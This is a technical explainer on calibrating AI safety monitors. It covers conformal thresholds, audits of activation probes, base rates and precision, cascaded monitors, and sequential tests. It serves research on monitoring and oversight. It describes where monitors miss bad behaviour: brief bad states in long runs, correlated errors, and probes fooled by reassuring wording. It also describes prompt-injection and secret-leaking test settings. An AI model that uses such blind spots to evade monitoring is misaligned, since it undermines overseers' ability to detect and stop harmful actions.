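Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that needs less data. It can limit the average of any bounded loss that only falls as the rule becomes more cautious. For false alarms, the loss is 1 if a benign unit raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. If R is the share of the n calibration units above a candidate threshold, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

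(n/(n + 1)) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1/(n + 1) treats the next unit as if it were certain to raise an alarm. The proof assumes that the calibration units and the new unit are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. If there are no ties, the new unit is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1. With 19 calibration units, it has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring above all of them, so the highest of the 19 scores is a valid threshold for a 5% limit. A 1% limit needs 99 calibration units.

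These 19 units are about a third of the data that the 95% guarantee requires. The method needs less because its 1 in 20 is an average over the new unit and over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A single set of 19 has a 38% chance (0.95^19) of giving a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and a 14% chance of giving one above 10%. More data makes the excess smaller, but it remains common. With 999 units, the method uses the 50th highest score, and the true rate exceeds 5% nearly half the time but stays below about 6.2% in 95% of calibrations. The simple method that Tong and colleagues simulated fails about half the time for the same reason.

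*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) separates these two kinds of validity and shows that the binomial condition exactly describes what an average-case method achieves for a single calibration set. The method is still useful, but the developer has to set the target false-alarm rate somewhat below the rate they want to guarantee.

An average guarantee suits a company that calibrates hundreds of monitors and cares about total review work, because thresholds that are too loose offset ones that are too strict. A team with one monitor has only one threshold, so it can't rely on this averaging. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe both kinds of calibration for scores from external verifiers, and recommend the stricter kind when a single violation is serious and there is enough data. Huang and colleagues use the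 average kind, with a 10% limit per agent run, on text records of what agents did. Their monitor warned of 56% to 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

### What counts as one unit

A false-alarm limit of 5% is ambiguous unless it specifies the unit, such as tokens or tasks. If each opportunity for an alarm in a benign task has an independent 5% chance of triggering one, a task with n opportunities raises at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95^n. That probability is 23% for five opportunities, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Under the same independence assumption, even a rate of 0.1% per token gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a 1,000-token response.

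Readings from one run are rarely independent, and dependence changes the answer a lot. If a single opportunity has false-alarm rate p, all that holds under every form of dependence is

p ≤ rate per task ≤ min(1, np)

If a task has ten opportunities for a false alarm, each with a 5% chance, the false-alarm rate per task can be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks set off all ten alarms, to 50%, if no task sets off more than one. In the shared-offset model, where half of the variance comes from an offset that stays the same throughout a run, the rate is about 25%. As Gao points out, no amount of testing on individual readings can determine the rate per task. The procedure avoids this problem by using the highest reading from each whole benign unit, which captures any dependence between readings.

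Calibrating on whole runs raises the threshold. In the running example with ten independent readings per run, a 5% false-alarm rate per run requires a threshold of about 2.57, compared with 1.64 for a single reading. The monitor then catches 45% of runs in which all ten readings come from the bad state, but only 10% of runs in which just one reading does. A brief period in the bad state is therefore hard to catch in a long run if the monitor can raise an alarm only on a single extreme reading.

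The choice of unit also determines how much calibration data there is. Fifty attempts at the same task may share a prompt, a topic and most of their systematic error, so treating them as independent units would invalidate the guarantee. A dataset with thousands of readings may contain only a few dozen units.

The overall rate can also stay within its limit while the rate on one kind of unit, such as fiction, is much higher. Vovk proposes fixing the categories in advance and comparing each new case only with calibration cases from its own category. For a probe, that could mean separate thresholds for fiction, code and ordinary chat. Each category then needs its own benign units, at least 299 for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. To be 95% confident about five categories at once, a developer could allow each a 1% chance of failure, which raises the minimum to 459 per category. Vovk also proves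 that the categories can't be made ever finer, because a method that guaranteed the error rate for each individual input, whatever the distribution, couldn't make useful predictions for most inputs.

Each added probe gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm, just as each added reading does. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) combines several scores computed from a model's outputs. It converts each score to the share of calibration examples that scored at least as high, counting the new example as one of them, and then applies a correction that allows for dependence between the scores. With four scores and a 10% limit on false alarms, one score can raise an alarm on its own only if its share is about 1.2% or less. A simpler option is to fix a formula that merges the probe readings into one number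 and calibrate that number like any other reading.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao applied the procedure to activation monitors in four settings, with limits of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence. Each setting had one monitor that used visible text, one that used activations and one that used both. Gao decided in advance that a monitor should detect at least 80% of bad units at each limit.

Models Under Pressure uses the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues. In LASR, the monitor predicts from a request whether the small model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse it. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The monitor reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B just after the model receives such a result and predicts whether the model will follow the hidden instructions. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent that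 operates business software through a browser will fail its task. The table gives the results for the main activation monitor in each setting.

| Setting | Alarm unit | Benign calibration units | AUROC | False alarms and detection, 5% limit | False alarms and detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Input | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| LASR | Request | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
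| AgentDojo | Security case, ten attempts | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Task template | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

No monitor met the target at both limits, but activations clearly helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. Part of the shortfall on Models Under Pressure probably comes from the small calibration set. With only 69 benign units, the threshold had to be the highest benign calibration score, and only 1.0% of benign test inputs exceeded it, well below the 5% limit. There is less room to loosen the threshold on LASR. Even a 5% threshold without the safety margin caught only 75% of refusals, so the main obstacle there is that refused and accepted requests overlap at high scores.

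Gao had seen results on both of these benchmarks before designing the audit, so they are weaker evidence than a fresh test. Of the 969 LASR test requests, 207 also appear in the official training set. On the other 762, the activation monitor still detected 71% and 77% of refusals.

LASR provides another case in which the probe with the lower AUROC did better at a particular limit. Gao retrained the probe to rank well only at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The experiment was exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

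A secondary AgentDojo monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% false-alarm limit it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The AUROC is based on single attempts, whereas the alarm rule applies to whole cases, each with up to ten attempts. The threshold was the second highest of 100 benign values, each of which was the highest score among the safe attempts at one case. An unsafe attempt can outscore most safe attempts, which is enough for a high AUROC, and still fall below that threshold.

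The change of unit can't be the whole explanation. If scores for single attempts followed two normal distributions with equal spread and an AUROC of 0.92, a threshold this strict would still catch at least 19% of unsafe attempts, or about seven of the 38 unsafe cases. Some benign cases in the calibration set must have scored higher than those distributions predict. The threshold was also stricter than the test required, since none of the 75 benign test cases exceeded it. None exceeded the threshold for the 10% limit either, and the monitor caught four of the 38 unsafe cases at that threshold.

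Because the sample is small, zero detections in 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Before running the test, Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao labels the result "support-insufficient" and did not add cases, though two more would have made little difference.

The ten-attempt unit matters much more. It represents a system that may retry a task up to ten times, and it counts alarms after all the attempts have finished. A system that stops at its first alarm or tries each task only once would behave differently. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit was 36%, compared with 5% for ten attempts. The 36% figure is based on only 14 unsafe cases. The combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used.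 Developers therefore can't use the audit to determine how well these monitors would work on single runs.

AgentDojo's thresholds for the 10% limit failed in the opposite direction, by allowing too many false alarms. The activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 benign test cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors on 15 each (20.0%). The activation threshold was the fifth highest of 100 benign calibration scores. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, this would put the true false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence, so the calibration set was large enough. The probability of 14 or more false alarms would then be only 0.17%, even allowing for bad luck in the calibration set. Gao concludes that the two sets differed.

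That is probably right, though the 0.17% is also only valid if cases are independent. Gao split the data so that no user task appeared in both sets, but cases within a set can share a task. If those cases tend to raise false alarms together, a count of 14 is less surprising. Either way, the conditions for the guarantee didn't hold. The alarms were also spread unevenly across the benchmark. At the 5% limit, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack, where its rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

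The monitor had to abstain on ST-WebAgentBench because it had too few independent benign examples for calibration. The test produced 2,237 readings, but the calibration set contained only 23 independent benign task templates, and the monitor needed 59 for a 5% false-alarm limit or 29 for a 10% limit. Its threshold was therefore infinite, and Gao does not report the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. With 23 templates, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be certified at 95% confidence is 12.2%. Conformal risk control would have allowed a 5% limit with the same 23 templates, using their highest score as the threshold, but with a 31% chance that the true rate was above 5%.

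## What an alarm is worth when the bad state is rare

Someone deciding whether to stop a model needs to know what share of the monitor's alarms are genuine. That share depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as on how good the monitor is, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per run doesn't mean that 99% of alarms are genuine.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

An alarm can be "calibrated" in two senses. The first is that its false-alarm rate matches what the developer promised, which the ranking procedure can guarantee using only benign examples. The second is that the monitor's probabilities are accurate, so that about 30% of the runs it scores at 30% turn out to be bad. A monitor can have either property without the other. For example, a monitor that gives every run the base rate as its score has perfectly calibrated probabilities but is useless as an alarm.

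A probe that ranks cases well can still give inaccurate probabilities. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a mean expected calibration error of 0.341 for probes that rank correct medical statements above incorrect ones, far above the 0.05 that researchers conventionally accept. This error is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency across groups of cases with similar stated probabilities. Platt scaling, which refits the probability as a logistic function of the score on labelled data, reduced the error to 0.135. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which tests monitors for physics shortcuts in language models, the monitor with the highest AUROC also had the highest calibration error.

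### One bad run in 10,000

Suppose a developer monitors a million agent runs, of which one in 10,000 is bad. The monitor detects 95% of bad runs and has a 1% false-alarm rate, which is better than most results reported so far.

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 95 |
| Benign | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94%) are true. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the reviewers spend about 841 hours, or nearly nine hours per bad run found.

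Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in terms of odds. If b is the base rate, then

odds that an alarm is true = [b/(1 − b)] × [detection rate / false-alarm rate]

An alarm is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of a bad run by 95, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999. Better detection would barely help, because even a monitor that caught all 100 bad runs would be right in only 1% of its alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise the share of true alarms to 8.7%. Raising it to half would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, and certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent benign runs.

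A monitor's precision is the share of its alarms that are true. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against deepfakes rather than probes, describes a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 0.1% of benign interactions. If one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, the defence's precision is 47.4%. If one in 10,000 were an attack, its precision would be about 8%, although its AUROC would be the same. The paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, since developers rarely know the true one.

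Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the precision of a probe that predicts whether an AI agent's next output will leak a secret. The agent, Qwen3-32B, holds a secret such as a deploy token, and a second agent keeps asking for it. The probe reads Qwen3-32B's activations just before each output. It caught 31 of 38 leaks in 1,825 model calls, and 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. About 2% of all calls were leaks, because the experiment put the agent under constant pressure. If one call in 10,000 were a leak and the probe's error rates stayed the same, about 0.15% of flagged calls would be real leaks.

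### Correcting a probability for the base rate

Most researchers train probes on roughly equal numbers of bad and benign examples, so the scores, read as probabilities, assume that half of all cases are bad. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction. If p is the probability under the training base rate b, the probability p′ under a new base rate b′ satisfies

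p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)] × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of good and bad runs gives a run p = 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1 that it is bad. If only one run in 10,000 is bad, the odds become 99 to 9,999, and the corrected probability is just under 1%. The run would need an original p of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being bad. For a linear probe, the correction subtracts 9.21 from the score s. Every score moves by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change.

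The correction works only if p is right for the training mix, which is hard to check at the extreme scores that matter here. A balanced test set of 1,000 cases is too small to show whether a score of 0.9999 should have been 0.999. But if one run in 10,000 is bad, a score of 0.9999 corrects to a 50% probability and a score of 0.999 to 9%.

Adjusting for the base rate also assumes that bad cases and benign cases each look the same in use as in training, and that only their proportions change. This assumption fails when a probe trained on instructed lies is used to catch spontaneous ones, and no base-rate adjustment will fix that.

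### Adding a second check

A developer can send every run that raises an alarm to a second monitor. Suppose the second monitor detects 90% of bad runs, has a 1% false-alarm rate, and makes errors independently of the probe. It flags about 86 of the 95 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so 46% of the runs flagged by both are bad. It also misses nine or ten bad runs that the probe caught, so overall detection falls from 95% to 85.5%.

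Independence here means that, among benign runs, a false alarm from the probe doesn't make a false alarm from the second monitor more likely, and likewise for detections among bad runs. This is a strong assumption, because a joke about fraud that triggers a false alarm from the probe may well trigger one from a language model that reads the transcript. The table shows what happens as the second monitor repeats more of the probe's false alarms, with its own false-alarm rate across all benign runs held at 1%.

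| Probe's false alarms that the second monitor repeats | False alarms left | Share of surviving alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 46% |
| 5% | 500 | 15% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Even a modest overlap between the two monitors' false alarms removes most of the gain from adding the second. In the shared-offset model, about 13% of false alarms repeat at the next reading. If a second monitor repeated the same share of the probe's false alarms, about 1,300 would remain, and only 6% of the alarms raised by both monitors would be true. The developer can't measure this overlap by testing each monitor separately, and has to apply the second monitor to benign runs that the probe flagged and count how many it flags too.

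Raghav paired the probe with a text monitor that read the same input, and halted the agent only if both raised an alarm. With thresholds that halted at most 5% of episodes without a leak, the probe alone caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes and the best pair caught 9. The text monitors missed most leaks at these thresholds, so requiring both alarms discarded leaks that the probe had caught. Raghav recommends sending alarms to a reviewer with different information, such as a human or a check on the drafted reply.

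Just after the agent had read the secret, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures, whether or not the operator allowed them. A monitor that checks the operator's rule could remove the false alarms on allowed disclosures, but another monitor that predicts disclosure would probably repeat them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives better evidence for combining a probe with a text classifier. On attempts to get weapons information from Claude, the scores of a probe and a small text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Because these were all attacks, the correlation is stronger evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. But the paper also compared the combinations when each refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and the probe with the small classifier let through the fewest attacks.

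A two-stage version then ran on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without affecting the responses. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier, and the system used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. It would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent on. The 0.05% includes correct refusals as well as false alarms. The system added about a fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

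Averaging scores keeps information that a yes-or-no vote discards. If two monitors make independent errors within each state, it is best to add their log-likelihood ratios, so a very high score from one can outweigh a mildly reassuring score from the other. If their errors overlap, the sum counts the shared part twice and overstates the evidence. Fitting a weight for each monitor on labelled cases that both have scored reduces this problem.

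### Screening for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues studied their high-stakes probes as a low-compute first check before larger monitors. A high-stakes situation, such as a request for medical advice, doesn't imply that the model is misbehaving, so an alarm only means that the conversation should be examined more closely.

The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and removed those that a simple classifier could sort by their vocabulary. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations in which people try to get harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these datasets too, and the researchers balanced each one so that half its examples were high-stakes.

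The paper's main probe learns how much weight to give each token's activations. It had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. On the balanced test sets, about 98% of the probe's alarms at that threshold would be true. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, about 30% of its alarms would be true.

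Some of the errors come from alarming words, even though the researchers tried to filter the training data. The probe flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It also missed prompts with reassuring words, such as those advocating "responsible money laundering". A larger monitor may be able to correct these mistakes because it can interpret the whole message.

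The labels are also uncertain. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time. Some of the "false alarms" at a 1% threshold may therefore be mislabeled high-stakes conversations.

The probe's probabilities were mostly too low on the test set, where half the conversations were high-stakes. When it gave a conversation a 60% chance of being high-stakes, the true share was usually higher. Suppose it was 80%. But if only one conversation in 100 is high-stakes in use, the true share at that score falls to about 4%, so a probability of 60% is far too high.

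McKenzie and colleagues combined the probe with a larger monitor by sending the monitor the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, where they expected the probe to be least certain, and averaging the two scores. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model worked as well as running that model on everything. Even a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the results. Adding the probe did not make the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, more accurate, but the combination performed nearly as well as running that monitor on everything and used much less computation. Combining the probe with one weak prompted model gave much worse results than using the probe alone.

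Choosing cases near the median score is a good way to find uncertain ones only when high-stakes and ordinary conversations are about equally common. If high-stakes conversations are rare, the median score belongs to an ordinary conversation, and the larger monitor would review cases that are almost certainly benign. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this method for a deployed system.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their cyberattack probe instead. They use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send all other prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The error bars overlap, so the saving in cost is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

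Screening for high-stakes conversations can also make other alarms more informative. Suppose deception is ten times as common in those conversations as in general. Running a deception monitor only on them multiplies the odds that an alarm is correct by about ten, provided the monitor's error rates stay the same. The drawback is that the monitor can't catch deception in any other conversation.

### Which alarms are worth acting on

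An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the extra cost of raising an alarm on a benign run instead of staying silent. Let C_miss be the extra cost of staying silent on a bad run. If P is the probability that the run is bad, an alarm has the lower expected cost when

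(1 − P) · C_FA < P · C_miss

which is the same as P > C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss). Bayes' theorem turns this into a cutoff on the likelihood ratio:

f₁(x)/f₀(x) > [(1 − b)/b] × [C_FA/C_miss]

This is the Neyman–Pearson rule again, but the cutoff now depends on the base rate and how bad each kind of error is, instead of on a chosen false-alarm rate. The table applies the rule to a single reading in the running example, where one case in 10,000 is bad.

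| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | Alarm if the reading exceeds | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5.11 | Almost 0 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.80 | 0.26% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 31% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | −1.80 | 96% | 99.7% |

With a reading this weak, the best rule is often close to ignoring the probe or raising an alarm on everything. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, using the probe lowers the expected harm by only 1% compared with having no monitor. The monitor that detects 95% of bad states and raises a false alarm in 1% of other cases would lower it by 85%, although more than 99% of its alarms are false.

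The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. Halting a benign run usually does more harm than having someone look at it, so Raghav recommends two thresholds, a low one for sending a call to review and a high one for stopping the agent. In episodes without a leak, only 5.5% of calls were flagged, but 59% of episodes had at least one flag, so a rule that halted the agent at every flag would have stopped 59% of these episodes.

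Kramár and colleagues give the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate, which corresponds to a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 10. Because the weights apply to rates, the relative harm they imply for a single miss and a single false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting treats a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the false-alarm rate has the larger weight. Gao proposes a similar objective, the benefit of detections minus the costs of false alarms and of running the monitor. It also uses rates, so the benefit and cost figures have to include the base rate. Gao did not measure what reviewing or blocking a run costs.

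### When nobody knows the base rate

It may seem possible to work out the base rate from the number of alarms. If a is the share of all runs that raise an alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then a = d·b + f·(1 − b), and so

b = (a − f)/(d − f)

Saerens and colleagues compare this formula with an iterative method that needs no threshold. The iterative method starts from the training base rate, corrects each case's probability, uses the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In a simulation where 10% of cases belonged to the rarer class, the iterative method's average estimate was 14.7% and the formula's was 18.1%.

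Errors of that size would be tolerable for a common state, but for a rare one they can be larger than the base rate itself. In the example of a million runs, suppose the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 1% when it is really 1.1%. The formula then gives a base rate of 0.12%, about twelve times the true one. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.9%, the estimate is negative. The developer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point to get a useful estimate.

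Another option is the min-max rule, which picks the threshold with the lowest expected loss under the worst possible base rate. This can be far too cautious when the bad state is rare. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the min-max threshold in the running example is −1.36, and 91% of benign readings raise an alarm. That threshold is optimal for a base rate of about 6%, which a developer may have good reason to rule out.

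Checking a random sample by hand can at least put an upper limit on the base rate. If 10,000 randomly chosen runs contain no bad ones, the base rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, and at most about 2.8% of the example monitor's alarms are true. But this only works if the checkers would recognise a bad run, which is doubtful for a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript.

Often, deciding whether to act on an alarm requires only a judgement about whether the base rate is above a break-even point, not an estimate of the rate itself. An alarm from the example monitor multiplies the odds by 95. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting on the alarm is worthwhile as long as more than about one run in 95,000 is bad. People who disagree about whether the base rate is one in 1,000 or one in 50,000 can still agree to act, because both rates are above that point.

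If nobody has ever confirmed a positive case, the detection rate is uncertain too. The developer can still choose a threshold that produces a manageable number of alarms, and review them. But a long series of false alarms is weak evidence about whether the monitor works, because a monitor that could detect nothing would produce the same record. If one run in 10,000 is bad, a monitor with 95% detection and a 1% false-positive rate has a 39% chance that its first 100 alarms are all false.

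## Adding up evidence over many readings

In the running example, a single reading catches 9% of bad cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. An agent run produces many readings. If the probe's errors are independent from one reading to the next, the log-likelihood ratios add, so even a weak probe can provide strong evidence over many readings.

The simplest method is to wait for a fixed number of readings, n, and average them. The average has standard deviation 1/√n, so a threshold of 2.33/√n gives a 1% false-alarm rate. Catching 95% of the runs that are bad throughout requires their mean of 1 to be at least 1.64 of these standard deviations above the threshold. So √n must be at least 2.33 + 1.64 = 3.97, which means 16 readings.

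### Wald's sequential test

Many runs look clearly bad or clearly benign long before the sixteenth reading. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). It works as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and miss rate β.
2. Set an upper limit of log[(1 − β)/α] and a lower limit of log[β/(1 − α)].
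3. Start a total at zero, and add the log-likelihood ratio of each new reading.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches the upper limit, and declare the run benign if it reaches the lower one. Otherwise take another reading.

With 1% false alarms and 5% misses, the limits are 4.55 and −2.99. Suppose the readings are 1.2, 0.3, 2.0, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.6. Subtracting ½ from each gives the log-likelihood ratios, and their running total is 0.7, 0.5, 2.0, 2.4, 3.7, 4.8. The monitor raises an alarm at the sixth reading, when the total passes 4.55, although none of the readings exceeds 2.33, the threshold for a single reading.

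The limits are set so that any sequence of readings ending at the upper limit is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable under the bad state as under the benign one. Summing over all such sequences shows that the detection rate is at least (1 − β)/α times the false-alarm rate. If the total always landed exactly on a limit, the two error rates would be exactly α and β.

The test's expected length follows from Wald's result that the average final total equals the average number of readings multiplied by the average log-likelihood ratio per reading. On bad runs, the total ends near 4.55 in 95% of cases and near −2.99 in the other 5%, which averages to 4.18. Each reading on a bad run adds 0.5 nats on average, so the test needs 4.18/0.5, or about 8 readings. The same calculation gives about 6 for benign runs. These are averages, and an unlucky run can take more than 16 readings.

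In many cases, the sequential probability ratio test needs on average at most half as many readings as a fixed-length test with the same error rates (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Sequential probability ratio test*). Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer readings on average, whichever of the two states the system is in.

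The total usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it, which statisticians call overshoot. In the running example, overshoot adds one or two readings to the average bad run and lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.6%. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's limits don't strictly guarantee both error rates. Those limits guarantee only that the two rates add up to at most α + β and that the false-alarm rate is at most α/(1 − β), which is 1.05% here. Limits of log(1/α) and log β guarantee both error rates. Here they are 4.61 and −3.00, barely wider than Wald's, so the stricter guarantee requires almost no extra readings.

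A wrong guess about the bad state does more damage. Suppose the test assumes that bad readings average 1, but they actually average 0.5. The average log-likelihood ratio is then zero, so the total moves randomly between the limits with no tendency to rise. The test takes about 18 readings on average, more than the fixed-length test, and raises an alarm on only about 40% of bad runs. This could easily happen to a developer who estimates f₁ from staged lies and then has to detect subtler ones.

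The lower limit is also a problem for a monitor, because an SPRT stops taking readings once it has classified a run as benign. That is safe only if the state can't change later in the run.

### When readings share an error

So far the readings have been independent. If the readings from one run share an offset, taking more of them can improve detection only up to a limit.

Suppose that each reading has variance 1 and that any two readings from the same run have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of ρ. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

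Var(mean) = [n + n(n − 1)ρ]/n² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n. With unlimited readings the variance falls only to ρ, so the standard deviation of the mean never drops below √ρ. The threshold for 1% false alarms is then 2.33√ρ, and the detection rate is

Φ(1/√ρ − 2.33)

At a correlation of 0.2, this is Φ(2.24 − 2.33), or 46%.

| Readings averaged | Detection, independent | Detection, correlation 0.2 | Detection, correlation 0.5 |
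|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 4 | 37% | 23% | 14% |
| 16 | 95% | 37% | 17% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 45% | 18% |
| No limit | 100% | 46% | 18% |

All of these results are at a 1% false-alarm rate. With a correlation ρ = 0.2 between readings, sixteen readings provide only as much information as four independent ones, and no number of readings can provide more than 1/ρ, or five, independent readings' worth. The last column uses the shared-offset model from earlier.

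If the readings are normally distributed, equally correlated and shifted by the same amount in a bad run, the likelihood ratio depends only on their mean, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other way of combining them can beat the ceiling. Reducing the error they share does raise it. Halving the correlation to 0.1, with the total variance unchanged, raises the ceiling from 46% to 80%. A developer whose monitor has levelled off at 46% should therefore improve the probe, for example by removing whatever makes it react to fiction, before collecting more readings from each run.

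An SPRT that treats correlated readings as independent does not achieve its intended error rates. In a benign run with offset B, the average log-likelihood ratio per reading is B − ½. If B is above ½, the total tends to rise, and each reading makes a false alarm more likely. With a correlation of 0.2, about 13% of benign runs have such an offset, and about 13% of benign runs end in a false alarm instead of the intended 1%.

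In principle, the remedy is to use the likelihood ratio of the whole sequence, which accounts for the correlation between readings. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Wald's bounds on the error rates then still hold, but his formulas for the average length don't. In this example, a sequence of any length supplies at most 2.5 nats of evidence on average, and most bad runs never reach either limit.

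Correlation that fades with distance is much less harmful. Neighbouring tokens may have nearly the same score because they belong to the same phrase. If neighbours correlate at 0.9 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further token, about 19 readings are worth one independent reading. The monitor then needs roughly 300 tokens instead of 16, but more readings keep making the average more accurate. A developer can tell the two cases apart by averaging the scores within each benign run and comparing the averages across runs. If their spread stops shrinking as the runs get longer, the remaining spread is shared error.

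### Checking after every reading

Checking a 16-reading test after every reading raises its false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the average so far exceeds the 1% threshold for that number of readings, 2.33/√n. Each check alone has a 1% false-alarm rate, but the chance of at least one false alarm by the sixteenth reading is between 5% and 6%. This is less than the 15% that 16 independent checks would give, because successive averages share most of their readings. The rate keeps growing with more readings, and if the run never ended, a false alarm would be certain. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes how, in general, fixed-sample tests lose their guarantees when the data influence the decision to stop.

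An e-process avoids this. It is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected value of at most 1 in the benign state at whatever moment the monitor stops, even if the readings determine that moment. The product of the likelihood ratios so far is an example. In the benign state, the expected value of the next factor is

∫ [f₁(x)/f₀(x)] f₀(x) dx = ∫ f₁(x) dx = 1

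so on average the product neither grows nor shrinks.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain such processes through betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each reading that the run is bad. If the run is benign, the game is fair at best, so the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich. Ville's inequality makes this precise. In the benign state,

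P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This holds because a gambler who stops on first reaching 1/α has an expected final wealth of at most 1. That expected wealth is also at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α, so the probability can't exceed α. A monitor that raises an alarm when the product reaches 100 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per run, no matter how long the run is or how often the monitor checks. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses the same property to decide when a model can stop reasoning, and contrasts it with p-values, which require a sample size chosen in advance.

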